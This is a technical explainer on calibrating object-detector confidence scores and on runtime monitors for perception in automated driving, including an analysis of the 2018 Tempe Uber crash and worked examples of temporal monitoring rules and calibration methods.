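# Calibration of Object Detectors and Runtime Monitoring in Safety-Critical Perception

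## What an object detector reports and how a monitor uses it

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image or a laser scan and returns a list of the objects it finds, such as cars, pedestrians, railway signals or runways. Each entry has a box around the object, a class (the kind of object) and a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 that is supposed to reflect how likely the detection is to be right. Cars with driver assistance, driverless cars, and experimental systems for trains and aircraft rely on these lists because simpler programs cannot reliably detect pedestrians in camera images.

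A confidence score looks like a probability, and engineers would like to use it as one, but it is usually too high straight after training. Calibration is the agreement between the scores and how often the detections are correct; the word also refers to the procedure that produces this agreement. The scores also matter in runtime monitors, components that check perception during operation and raise an alarm when it appears to have failed.

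### From camera frame to brakes

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a safety case for a car that approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h, using a camera that delivers ten frames a second. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. This one follows a template from *The missing link* (2021), which traces patterns of perception error to hazards for the whole vehicle.

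The detector returns many boxes for each frame, a large share of them with low scores. The software discards every box that scores below an operating threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames, and a planner uses these tracks to decide whether to brake or steer.

The tracker can bridge short gaps between detections. In *ByteTrackV2* (2023), a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements) predicts where each known object should be in the new frame, and the tracker matches the new boxes to these predictions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues pointed out in *ByteTrack* (2021) that most trackers keep only boxes that score above a high threshold. Half-hidden objects tend to score low, so this loses real objects and breaks their tracks into pieces. Their method matches the high-scoring boxes to tracks first, then tries to match the low-scoring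 boxes to the remaining tracks. Added to nine existing trackers, it raised IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker identifies each object over time, by 1 to 10 points. Low-scoring boxes that fit no track are still discarded as background, so an object that has scored low from the start never gets a track.

A miss is a real object with no matching detection. One miss rarely matters. In Salvi and colleagues' case, the tracker drops the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and they calculate that five more misses lead to a collision. Those fourteen frames last 1.4 seconds, during which the approaching car travels almost 16 metres.

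Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to put a price on such a gap. If a car closes at speed v on an object that keeps a constant speed, at distance R and with a reaction delay t, it needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2(R − vt)).

With the stopped car 30 metres ahead and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the approaching car must brake at 2.3 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. After 1.4 seconds without a detection, only 14 metres remain and the required braking rises to 5.6 m/s², within the 4 to 6 m/s² range labelled critical.

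Fourteen misses in a row are more likely than they would be if misses were independent, because whatever hides an object in one frame usually still hides it a tenth of a second later. Salvi and colleagues tested a public detector, YOLOv5, on street images and reported misses in the region that matters for a collision in up to 23% of frames, even in conditions where they considered the detector reliable. At that rate, fourteen independent misses in a row would have a probability of about one in a billion. But in one recorded drive that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a detector combining laser and camera data produced no matching box for a car almost straight ahead for about 16 seconds.

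False alarms, detections that match no real object, have a different cost. In another recording a tracker followed a phantom 20 to 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The braking it called for was mild in every single frame, at most 1.6 m/s², but over the whole episode it added up to a speed loss of 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. On a motorway that would be a hazard for whoever is driving behind. (Kaul and colleagues computed these demands from recorded data; no car actually braked.)

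However, most errors are harmless. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in their study fell below the thresholds for critical effort. The remainder overstates the number of critical errors because the collision test ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were off the vehicle's path. Most collisions also have causes other than missed objects. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that, for planners trained together with their perception, 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions involved an object the system had not detected, while 71% to 85% involved objects it had detected. The collisions with detected objects came from errors in forecasting or planning, so a perfect detector would not have prevented them.

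### Hits, misses and the threshold

Whether a detection counts as correct depends on a matching rule. For camera images the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector places a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 4,000 square pixels, the combined area is 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. Most applications require at least 0.5, so this detection is a true positive. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7 for a runway detector, so the same box would count as two errors, a false alarm and a miss. For laser-based detectors, the measure is often the distance between box centres, and the cutoff is just as arbitrary.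 Kaul and colleagues use a 2-metre limit, so a car placed 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, even though a planner might cope with that error perfectly well.

Precision is the share of detections that are right. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the operating threshold. In an invented example, four pedestrians are in view, and the detector returns eight boxes with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The boxes at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15 are right.

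| Operating threshold | Boxes kept | Right | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Researchers usually rank detectors by average precision, shown in the last column. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The simplest way to calculate it is to go down the list of detections from the highest score, add up the precision at each point where another real object is found, and divide the sum by the number of real objects. An object that is never found contributes zero. False alarms further down the list therefore lower average precision very little, while every extra object found raises it. In the example, the lowest threshold has the best average precision but also four false alarms for four pedestrians.

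The same thing happens with real detectors. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) plotted average precision against the threshold for five detectors on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Average precision was highest at a threshold of zero for all five, but nobody would use that threshold in a car. Readers therefore cannot tell from a published average precision which threshold a system will use, or how many misses and false alarms it will produce at that threshold.

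Engineers have to choose the threshold by some other criterion. Dario and colleagues choose the value that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This is common practice but a little odd for a safety function, since F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, regardless of their consequences on the road. Using the same threshold for every detector does not work well either. Kaul and colleagues use 0.1 for all three of their systems and list this as a limitation of their study, because a score of 0.1 means different things for different detectors.

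### What a score of 0.9 should mean

The standard definition comes from image classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole picture. If a classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 of them should be right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it. For a detector, precision takes the place of accuracy. Suppose it returns 200 detections with scores near 0.9 and 150 of them are right. The precision in this group is 0.75, and the scores overstate it by 0.15. (Detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE, averages such gaps over all groups of scores.)

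A planner that treats the 0.9 score as a probability expects 20 false alarms among the 200 detections but gets 50. Suppose its designers decided that hard braking is worth the risk to following traffic only if the obstacle has at least a 0.8 probability of being real. All 200 detections pass this test, although their true precision of 0.75 is below the threshold. The error grows when the planner combines frames. If it treats two successive detections as independent evidence, it calculates the chance that both are false as 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, but with the true precision the chance is 0.25 × 0.25, or over 6%. With three detections, the planner underestimates the chance that all are false by a factor of almost 16. The real risk is higher still, because a reflection that causes one false detection will probably cause another. Guo and colleagues describe a related case, in which a car should rely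 more on its other sensors when its detector is unsure about an obstacle. An inflated score prevents that switch. Scores that are too low also do harm, because they lead the system to ignore or discount objects it has correctly detected.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated even if its scores do not help tell good boxes from bad ones. For example, it could give every box a score of 0.75 and be right three times in four. Calibration also depends on the matching rule, since raising the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.7 makes some correct detections wrong without changing their scores.

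Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than those of earlier decades but much more overconfident. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse. They also supplied the best-known correction for this overconfidence.

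Their remedy, temperature scaling, works on the logits, the raw numbers that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. It divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, which is fitted on labelled data kept out of training. For a yes-or-no decision, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.1, which converts back to a score of 0.75, the correct value for the 200 detections. On a 110-layer network for the CIFAR-100 image collection, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it did better than more elaborate methods on most of the image tasks.

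Two features of temperature scaling carry over to detectors. It assumes that the data used for fitting come from the same source as the data met later, so a temperature fitted on clear days may not calibrate scores in fog. It also preserves the order of a detector's yes-or-no scores. If it maps 0.9 to 0.75, a threshold of 0.75 on the scaled scores keeps the same boxes as a threshold of 0.9 on the raw scores. The planner gets better-calibrated scores, but scaling does not detect any additional objects.

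### Monitors, conditions and fallbacks

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a runtime monitor as a component close to the perception function that is meant to detect hazardous errors and alert the rest of the system. The monitor also makes errors, including false alarms, in which it rejects correct output. These differ from a detector's false detections, such as reporting a car that isn't there.

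Some monitors check the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as types of road, weather and time of day. Salvi and colleagues defined an ODD for their detector that includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather on city streets and highways. Its exclusions include clear nights on city streets when brightness and contrast fall to particular values. The detector can still make errors inside the ODD, where they report a relevant miss in up to 23% of frames.

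Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector receives in use and the data used to train or calibrate it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes in how a scene looks, caused by fog, darkness or a noisy sensor, from changes in what it contains, such as an overturned truck. Shift can occur even within the operational design domain (ODD). For example, designers may list snow as a permitted condition but train the detector on very few snowy images.

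After an alarm, the system needs a fallback, a safe action to take. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most research on monitors covers only raising the alarm. The usual fallbacks are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing over control is dangerous if the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop is dangerous on a highway. Frequent false alarms therefore make the system less safe as well as less convenient.

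Guerin and colleagues measure this trade-off using safety gain (the hazard that the monitor removes), residual hazard (the hazard that remains) and availability cost (the useful operation lost to needless rejections). Salvi and colleagues applied these measures to monitors that predict dangerous misses from weather, scene and image quality alone. A neural network achieved a safety gain of 0.005 at an availability cost of 0.77, which would leave the car unable to use its detector most of the time. Their own rule-based monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03, but its safety gain was zero. They argue that little hazard was left to remove within the ODD. Even if so, a monitor that removes no hazard does not justify even a small loss of availability. The conditions alone are evidently not enough to identify which frames contain an error, which is one reason to examine the detector's own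 output.

### Three uses of the scores

The operating threshold is already a simple monitor because it rejects individual detections with low scores. If the scores are calibrated, one in five detections scored at 0.8 should be wrong, and designers can weigh that error rate against the consequences of unnecessary braking when they set the threshold. But every real object that the threshold removes becomes a miss. Ferreira and colleagues report that score-based methods, developed mostly for classifiers, are promising at flagging unfamiliar or corrupted inputs but weaker at flagging actual errors.

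A monitor can also condense the scores into one number for the whole frame, and reject the frame or alert the driver when that number is low. This can fail completely at detecting misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a monitor that treats a laser scan as more likely to contain an error when its highest score is lower. It ranked a scan with a missed object as more suspect than one without at a rate of 0.436, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and averaging over four frames made it slightly worse. They suggest the likely reason is that scans with misses tend to be crowded, so at least one object usually gets a very high score.

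Finally, a monitor can follow detections over time. If a car is detected with a score of 0.9 in one frame, is missed in the next and is then detected again, it was probably there throughout, and the monitor can raise an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that apply such rules and others that learn from data how the labels and sizes of boxes normally behave. These checks can expose a miss only if the detector found the object at some point.

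An object that never gets a box escapes all three. In the earlier example, 150 of the 200 detections, now correctly rescored at 0.75, are right. Recall is 94% if the scenes held 160 real objects and 10% if they held 1,500. Calibration is equally good in both cases because it is calculated only from the boxes the detector reported. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner receives no low score that would prompt caution, and that part of the road looks empty. Some monitors therefore search the detector's internal signals for signs of a miss.

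## The 2018 Tempe crash and monitors that check detections over time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away, and that the software tracked her until the car hit her. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going.

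### What the car detected

The car carried a laser scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras. Software combined their signals and sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary.

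Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. The NTSB's timeline shows how often this happened.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from laser, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the lane |
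| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. When her classification held steady for a few tenths of a second, the software had enough positions to work out that she was moving, but it assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane. When the classification next changed, the software treated her as stationary again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and doing so might not have been enough to predict her path, because it didn't assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

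At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to change the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. Based on the recorded speeds, she was then about 22 metres ahead, so the car would have had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop before reaching her.

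In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to step in, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown instead of braking as hard as it could. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

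Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s² and would have slowed by only about 13 km/h in 1.2 seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of impact. If it had predicted the path correctly then, it could have stopped in that distance with ordinary braking of about 3 m/s², assuming a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds.

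### Design, driver and company

The unstable classes were a perception failure. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will make such errors, and directed most of its criticism at the lack of other safeguards. Discarding positions, ignoring the possibility that people cross between crosswalks, and holding back the brakes were all design decisions. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with that braking system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

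The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video of the operators. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. People are poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not taken this risk seriously enough. The agency also found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's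 crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

### Checking detections against each other

A monitor can compare the detector's output from one frame to the next, even without access to the true class of an object on the road. If the detector labels the same object a vehicle in one frame and a bicycle in a later one, at least one of those labels is wrong.

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, cited the Tempe investigation as an example of this kind of error. They had introduced model assertions in a 2018 workshop paper. An assertion is a short program that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a suspected error is. Their "flicker" assertion links overlapping boxes across frames into one object and fires if that object disappears and reappears within a set time, such as one second. Their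 "appear" assertion flags objects that are detected only briefly and are probably false detections. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

The team ran these assertions on video of a street at night and inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flicker alarms and 88% of the appear alarms. These figures don't measure how many errors the assertions missed. Some of the flagged errors involved boxes with scores in the top 6%, so a monitor that flags only low scores would have missed them. For flicker, the score came from the neighbouring frames, since a missing box has none. The assertions need closely spaced frames, so Kang and colleagues did not use flicker on a driving dataset with two labelled frames a second, where too much can change between frames.

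Class changes are harder to check, because many trackers only link boxes of the same class. If the detector's label for a vehicle changes from car to van, such a tracker reports that a car has vanished and a van has appeared. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) hid the classes from the tracker, let it link boxes by position and appearance, and then compared the classes of the linked boxes. They also divided the image into 54 regions and recorded which classes and box sizes occurred in each region of the training data. Their monitor raises an alarm if the detector reports a van in a region where the training data had none, if a van is far too small for its region, or if an object vanishes in the middle of the image instead of leaving at the side.

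When the team planted errors in correctly labelled driving data, the monitor found all 180 class changes, with two false alarms, and 109 of 112 disappearances, with ten false alarms. It found only 27 of 34 abnormal locations, with five false alarms. The team attributed the high share of false alarms to too little variety in the eleven recorded drives used to build the region table. On the output of a real detector, 486 of 565 disappearance alarms were correct. Dario and colleagues class these checks as monitors of a model's behaviour rather than of its operating conditions or inputs.

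*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) replaced such hand-written programs with formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "previously" and "until". Engineers can state a rule precisely in this language, and a general tool checks it. One rule requires any object that scores above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image to have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Another requires an object's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%.

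The researchers connected the tool to a driving simulator and staged a cyclist crossing after sunset and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. They reported only computing time, which was about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects. The experiment shows that checking such rules takes little computing time, but it does not show how many dangerous errors the rules would find.

Somebody still has to think of each rule. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reduced this work with a method that learns from existing data how suspicious an observation is, across several sensors and over whole tracks. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied temporal rules directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes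 from an image. This avoids translating the image into objects first, a step that can go wrong. They tested it on robots handling objects, so its value for road scenes is still unknown.

### One rule on five frames

A simple rule of this kind is that an object with a score above 0.7 must be found again nearby within two frames. In symbols, for every frame t:

∀d ∈ D(t): s(d) > 0.7 → ∃d′ ∈ D(t+1) ∪ D(t+2): IoU(d, d′) ≥ 0.3

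Here D(t) is the set of boxes in frame t that pass the operating threshold, 0.5 in this example, and s(d) is the score of box d. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and → means "implies". "Nearby" means an IoU of at least 0.3. A stricter version also requires the two boxes to have the same class. Both versions would need an exception for objects leaving the image.

Suppose a person with a bicycle stays in view for five frames, in almost the same place, and the detector produces the following output.

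| Frame | Class | Score | Any class allowed | Same class required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle | 0.90 | | |
| 2 | Bicycle | 0.75 | Vehicle from frame 1 found | |
| 3 | No box | | | Alarm: vehicle from frame 1 lost |
| 4 | No box | | Alarm: bicycle from frame 2 lost | Alarm: bicycle from frame 2 lost |
| 5 | Bicycle | 0.80 | | |

The basic rule counts the bicycle in frame 2 as a continuation of the vehicle, so it does not flag the class change and fires only at frame 4, after two misses. The stricter version fires one frame earlier. Neither can raise an alarm about the bicycle in frame 5 until frame 7, though a match in frame 6 would rule out that alarm sooner.

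The condition on the score is meant to limit the rule to objects that are probably real, so it depends on calibration. Suppose the detector is so overconfident that correcting its scores takes a temperature of 2. Boxes scored at 0.75 are then right only 63% of the time, and among 1,000 such boxes, about 370 are false detections instead of the expected 250. If each lasts a single frame, each sets off an alarm about the disappearance of an object that never existed.

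An underconfident detector has the opposite problem. If it lowers the 0.90 in frame 1 to 0.75 and the 0.75 in frame 2 to 0.63, frame 2 no longer meets the condition, so the basic rule raises no alert when the detector loses a real person for two frames.

Engineers can work around this for one detector in unchanging conditions by moving the cutoff, to about 0.845 for the overconfident detector. But the scores may shift later. If fog lowers the scores of real objects below the cutoff, the rule stops triggering when misses are likely to become more common.

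### How long to wait before an alarm

Two frames is probably too short a window. In the stopped-car example of Salvi and colleagues, the tracker bridges up to eight consecutive misses, so an alarm after two would usually flag a harmless gap. If a detector misses a real object in 10% of frames, independently, and otherwise scores it above 0.7, the basic rule fires about once every 11 seconds per object at ten frames a second. With a five-frame window, it fires about once every three hours, and the alarm still comes before the tracker drops the object. Real misses cluster, so alarms would be more frequent in practice.

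Some systems repair short gaps in detection instead of reporting them. *Albireo* (2026), a method for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps an established object through at most two missed frames if its last real match scored at least 0.5. This rule is nearly the same as the flicker monitor's and depends on calibration in the same way. A flicker monitor has to run before such a repair step, because the repair removes the flicker.

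Waiting for confirmation can make a monitor miss real errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) measured this effect in a different kind of monitor, which checks driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path and flags any path that contradicts the reasoning. Requiring two consecutive flags raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of contradictions caught from 88% to 60%. Requiring three lowered it to 44%. The test set contained only 25 contradictions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

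A fixed count also treats a slight deterioration and a total loss alike. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, let the evidence accumulate at its own pace. At each frame i their method measures tracking quality M(i) on a scale from 0 to 1 and compares it with a minimum acceptable level ε. A running total X starts at 1 and is multiplied at every frame by

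1 + λ(ε − M(i)),

where λ, which the method adjusts from past frames, sets how strongly each frame counts. Good frames leave X level or shrink it, and bad frames make it grow. The alarm sounds when X reaches 1/α. If the expected quality never falls below ε, the probability of a false alarm at any point in the video is at most α.

With α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. If ε is 0.5, λ stays at 1, and X starts at 1, then a drop in quality to 0.1 multiplies X by 1.4 per frame and triggers the alarm at the ninth frame. A drop to 0.4 triggers it at the 32nd frame.

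The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it applies to the quality measure, which may not reflect whether the tracker is following the right object. On the road there are no ground-truth boxes to compare with, so the measure has to come from the tracker's confidence. If the tracker switched to the wrong object with high confidence, there would be no alarm.

### What these checks could have caught in Tempe

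The basic rule would not have raised an alarm, because the software never stopped detecting Herzberg. The same-class version could have raised an alarm once her classification changed from "other" to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, but only if the earlier class had a score above 0.7. The NTSB's timeline lists no scores. A classifier that switches several times in about a second may well have given every class a low score, and the better its calibration, the more likely that is. A score threshold is therefore a poor condition for detecting class changes, and the check by Chen and colleagues doesn't use one.

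Kang and colleagues wrote an assertion for heart monitoring that fires when a classification changes and then changes back within 30 seconds. With the window cut to one second, it would have fired in Tempe about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the classification returned to "other". The NTSB calculated that full braking as late as 2 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time. A loud warning would therefore have given the operator almost two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, which is little time for somebody watching television.

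Nobody has published how often other objects changed class on that route. If parked cars and bushes did so every few seconds, the operator would have learned to ignore a class-change alarm, and connecting the alarm to the brakes would have caused the hard, unnecessary braking that Uber was trying to prevent. The alarm also doesn't indicate where the object is heading.

The more direct remedy is to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, as the tracker in Chen and colleagues' monitor does by ignoring class. Uber made this change to its path prediction after the crash, and added crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Because this software also recognised her correctly, the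 simulation cannot show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough if her class had kept changing.

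## Calibrating confidence by box position and size

A score of 0.8 may be more reliable for some boxes than for others, but a monitoring rule that covers every detection scored above 0.7 ignores the difference. Suppose a detector returns 100 large boxes and 100 small ones, all scored at 0.8, and 90 of the large boxes and 70 of the small ones are correct. Overall, 160 of the 200 boxes are correct, or 80%, so the detector appears perfectly calibrated. But the score is 0.1 too low for the large boxes and 0.1 too high for the small ones.

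On the road, small boxes often contain distant pedestrians or cars. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a car that covers 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres but 25 by 18 at 80 metres. Temperature scaling can't correct an error that depends on size, because it gives every box scored at 0.8 the same new score regardless of its size.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) presented an early framework for measuring and correcting errors in a detector's confidence scores. Its corrections are post-hoc calibrators, functions fitted after training that map raw scores to corrected ones without changing the detector. These calibrators can use a box's position and size as well as its score.

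### Measuring the error in groups

Under their definition, a detector is perfectly calibrated if

P(m = 1 | p, y, r) = p

for every score p, class y and box r, where m = 1 means that the detection matches a real object. The box r consists of four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height. So among pedestrian boxes of the same size, in the same place and with a score of 0.8, 80% should be right.

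No dataset contains enough identical boxes to check this directly. The researchers therefore sort detections into bins and compare precision with the average score in each. The result is the detection expected calibration error:

D-ECE = Σₙ (|I(n)| / |D|) · |prec(n) − conf(n)|

Here |I(n)| is the number of detections in bin n, |D| is the total number of detections, and prec(n) and conf(n) are the precision and average score of the detections in bin n.

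In the simplest version of D-ECE, the bins are equal intervals of the score. All 200 boxes in the example then fall into one bin, and the D-ECE is zero. If the bins also separate large boxes from small ones, the D-ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.7 − 0.8| = 0.1. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists four versions, which group detections by score alone, by score and location, by score and shape, or by all three.

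The choice of error measure can decide which calibrator looks better. Küppers and colleagues created artificial data in which the gap between score and precision grew towards the edges of the image. A calibrator that used only the score cut the score-only error from 7.3% to 1.1%, but cut the error grouped by position only from 11.2% to 8.7%. A calibrator that also used position did slightly worse on the first measure (2.2%) but much better on the second (3.3%). Real detectors also had larger calibration errors near the edges, where a pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first comes into view.

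### Three calibrators

Histogram binning splits the range of scores into equal intervals and measures the precision in each on a calibration set of labelled data kept out of training. Every later detection in an interval gets that precision as its new score. The extended version uses a grid over score, position and size, so in the example it would give the large boxes 0.9 and the small ones 0.7.

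This method assumes only that precision is roughly constant within each cell of the grid, and not that the error has a particular shape. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells. The researchers used 15 intervals when they binned by score alone. Using 15 for each of the five variables would create 15⁵, or 759,375 cells, so they used only three per variable. Even then, each cell needs many detections. If the true precision is 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 with 100 detections and 0.16 with eight.

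Logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, works on the logit z, the raw number behind the score. It assumes that the logits of right detections follow a normal distribution with mean μ₊, and that those of wrong detections follow one with mean μ₋ and the same variance σ². The logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

[(z − μ₋)² − (z − μ₊)²] / 2σ².

The z² terms cancel, which leaves a straight line, wz + c. The corrected score is

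q = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + c)).

Engineers only have to fit w and c. Temperature scaling is the special case in which c is zero and w is 1/T.

Each further variable adds one term to the line. In the example, a score of 0.8 has a logit of 1.39. Adding 0.81 for large boxes gives 0.9, and subtracting 0.54 for small boxes gives 0.7. This extension assumes that the variables are independent among correct detections and among wrong ones. It also can't lower scores at both edges of the image, because a straight line that falls towards the left edge rises towards the right. A more flexible version fits two joint normal distributions, each with its own correlations. It can lower scores at both edges, or only for small boxes near an edge.

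Beta calibration works on the score p itself. It replaces the normal distributions with beta distributions, a family of curves confined to the range from 0 to 1. The straight line becomes

a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c.

If a and b are equal, the method is the same as logistic calibration. If they differ, it can correct high scores more strongly than low ones, or the reverse. It also has independent and dependent versions.

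| Calibrator | Assumption | Numbers to fit, score only | Numbers to fit, all five variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Constant precision within a cell | 15 | 243 |
| Logistic, independent | Separate normal distributions, equal variance | 2 | 6 |
| Logistic, dependent | Joint normal distributions | | 61 |
| Beta, independent | Separate beta distributions | 3 | 11 |
| Beta, dependent | Joint beta distributions, positive correlations only | | 25 |

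### Results before and after calibration

Küppers and colleagues tested the calibrators on three detectors that others had already trained, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and SSD. They fitted them on 70% of a set of COCO photographs, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They ignored detections that scored below 0.3. With a required IoU of 0.6, logistic calibration gave these D-ECE values, in per cent:

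| Detector | By score: before | By score: after | By score and size: before | After calibrating on score only | After adding size (dependent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.2 | 1.3 | 18.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| R-FCN | 11.7 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| SSD | 6.6 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 5.6 |

SSD behaved much like the invented example. Calibrating on the score alone removed most of its score-only error but barely changed the error grouped by size. Adding box width and height to the calibration halved that error.

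Position helped less. When detections were grouped by score and position, score-only logistic calibration reduced the error of Faster R-CNN from 18.9% to 5.2%, and adding position gave 5.3%. Adding position to histogram binning reduced the error a little, from 5.1% to 4.6%. With all five variables, however, histogram binning did no better than its score-only version, and for SSD it did slightly worse. Dependent logistic calibration reduced the five-variable error of SSD from 10.2% to 5.1%.

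Some of the remaining error is probably noise. The researchers skipped bins with fewer than eight detections, but even if a detector is perfectly calibrated at 0.8, chance alone will produce an average gap of 12 percentage points in a bin of eight detections and 3 points in a bin of 100. A D-ECE of 4% or 5% over hundreds of sparse bins may therefore include little real miscalibration.

When calibration used only the score, histogram binning had the lowest error in every 2020 test, but other methods had lower error in most later tests. Küppers's thesis, *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), fits calibration methods to Cityscapes street images from Münster and Lindau and tests them on images from Frankfurt. At an IoU of 0.5, histogram binning reduced the score-only error of a Mask R-CNN detector from 10.8% to 3.3%, while logistic and beta calibration reduced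 it to 2.9%.

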